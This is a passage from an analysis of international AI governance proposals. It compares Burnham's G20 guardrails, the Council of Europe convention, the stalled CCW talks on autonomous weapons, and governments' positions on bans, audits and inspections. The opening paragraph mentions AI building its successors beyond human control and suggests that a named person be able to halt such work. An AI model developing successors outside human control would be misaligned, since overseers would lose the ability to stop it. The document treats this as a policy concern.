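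Burnham's remedy does not fully address the danger he describes. He warned that AI able to build itself without human control would be a "dangerous tipping point". *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reports that he also quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute to MPs. The institute wrote that companies already use AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development, but that how far the process will go is "highly uncertain". The first guardrail implies that people must be able to stop such a process, but it does not oblige anyone to stop it. A drafter could make it more precise by barring developers from letting AI train a successor unless a named person can halt the work at any time.

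The G20 works by consensus, so the United States and China would both have to accept the compact. That probably explains why Burnham chose general aims, which fall well short of what the parliamentarians backing ControlAI's campaign want.

### What survived in the Council of Europe

A proposed ban on some AI systems weakened during talks on the Council of Europe's convention. In 2021 the expert committee that prepared the negotiations recommended that the treaty provide for full or partial bans on AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk. The committee singled out biometric systems that could lead to mass surveillance and social scoring used to decide who receives essential services.

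Article 16 of the final text requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium, ban or other measure for uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The text does not itself ban any named practice, so a government that made the assessment and decided to ban nothing would comply. Two parties could also reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

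The European Commission and the United States dominated the two years of talks on the convention, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a summary of a study of the negotiations. The summary concludes that the exemptions for national security and private companies will probably make the convention less effective. It also finds that the compromises made the convention accessible to more countries and easier to adapt to new technology.

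The negotiators accepted a somewhat weaker convention to attract broad membership, but this has achieved little so far and may never succeed. The United States has not ratified the convention, and China took no part in the talks.

The MIRI agreement depends on much of what these negotiators removed or made optional, including a specific ban and coverage of both private companies and military projects. States that mostly share a commitment to democracy could not agree on these points, so the United States and China would presumably find them harder. But the European negotiators were dealing with surveillance and discrimination, which governments sometimes tolerate for their own benefit, and a government that feared extinction might bargain differently. The convention is better evidence about the Munich draft, which covers similar harms and also includes prohibitions, than about the MIRI agreement.

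### Why the talks on autonomous weapons stalled

The talks on autonomous weapons failed at an earlier stage, because states could not agree to negotiate. They took place in Geneva in November 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording then changed.

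| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
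| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The majority made one concession after another but did not get a mandate for a treaty. The immediate cause was Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate". Its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. The United States had also worked to weaken the text. The underlying cause was the CCW's practice of deciding by consensus, which let either country block what most others wanted. Løvold clearly favours binding rules, but the successive texts support his account.

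This outcome suggests that the 2023 compute-cap draft could meet resistance because it promises to negotiate the creation of an agency. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" even for talks whose result it could have vetoed.

The CCW is itself a framework convention, with five protocols on particular weapons, and a state that joined decades ago can still block a sixth. Singapore's convention or CIGI's could have the same problem. A voting rule in the convention that lets a large majority adopt a protocol for the states that want it could reduce the risk.

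A consensus rule does not always prevent a ban. In 1995, states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to a protocol against blinding laser weapons, before armies had come to depend on them. Armies already use AI to choose targets, and companies earn large sums from frontier models, so agreement on either is harder to reach.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons can still negotiate elsewhere. Governments banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 without the United States, Russia or China. Such a treaty can protect civilians in the countries that join and may discourage others from using the weapons. A treaty negotiated this way would do much less to prevent superintelligence, because the countries most likely to build it would not join. MIRI's plan to begin with the United States and China would remove Russia's veto but not the American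 one.

### Government positions on the main clauses

Governments agree most readily on testing and reporting. They have said much less about foreign inspectors, although the stricter drafts could not work without them. In the table, a dash means the government or text takes no clear position.

| Government or text | Ban | Audits | Inspections | New institution | Benefit-sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
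| United States | Opposes international control | — | — | Opposes new AI regulators, accepts a dialogue with China | — |
| China | — | — | — | Proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization | Yes, especially for developing countries |
| Finnish–Norwegian declaration | No | Yes, before deployment | "Verification", without details | To be explored | Access to expertise, and no wider gap in access to AI |
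| Paris Declaration | No | Yes, by independent evaluators | National oversight only | Possible mechanism for sharing incident reports | AI "widely available to all", as a general aim |
| Singapore | Too late for a halt, but limits on autonomous systems | Yes, before deployment | — | Yes, if necessary | A stake for all states |
| Britain | No | Yes, by independent experts | — | None proposed | Help from its AI Security Institute |
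| Sanders–Casar bill | Yes, with a pause from 10²⁵ operations | Yes, by a new US department | — | A US department, which would pursue international agreements | — |
| Council of Europe Convention | Each party decides | Risk assessments | No international inspectors | A conference of the parties | — |
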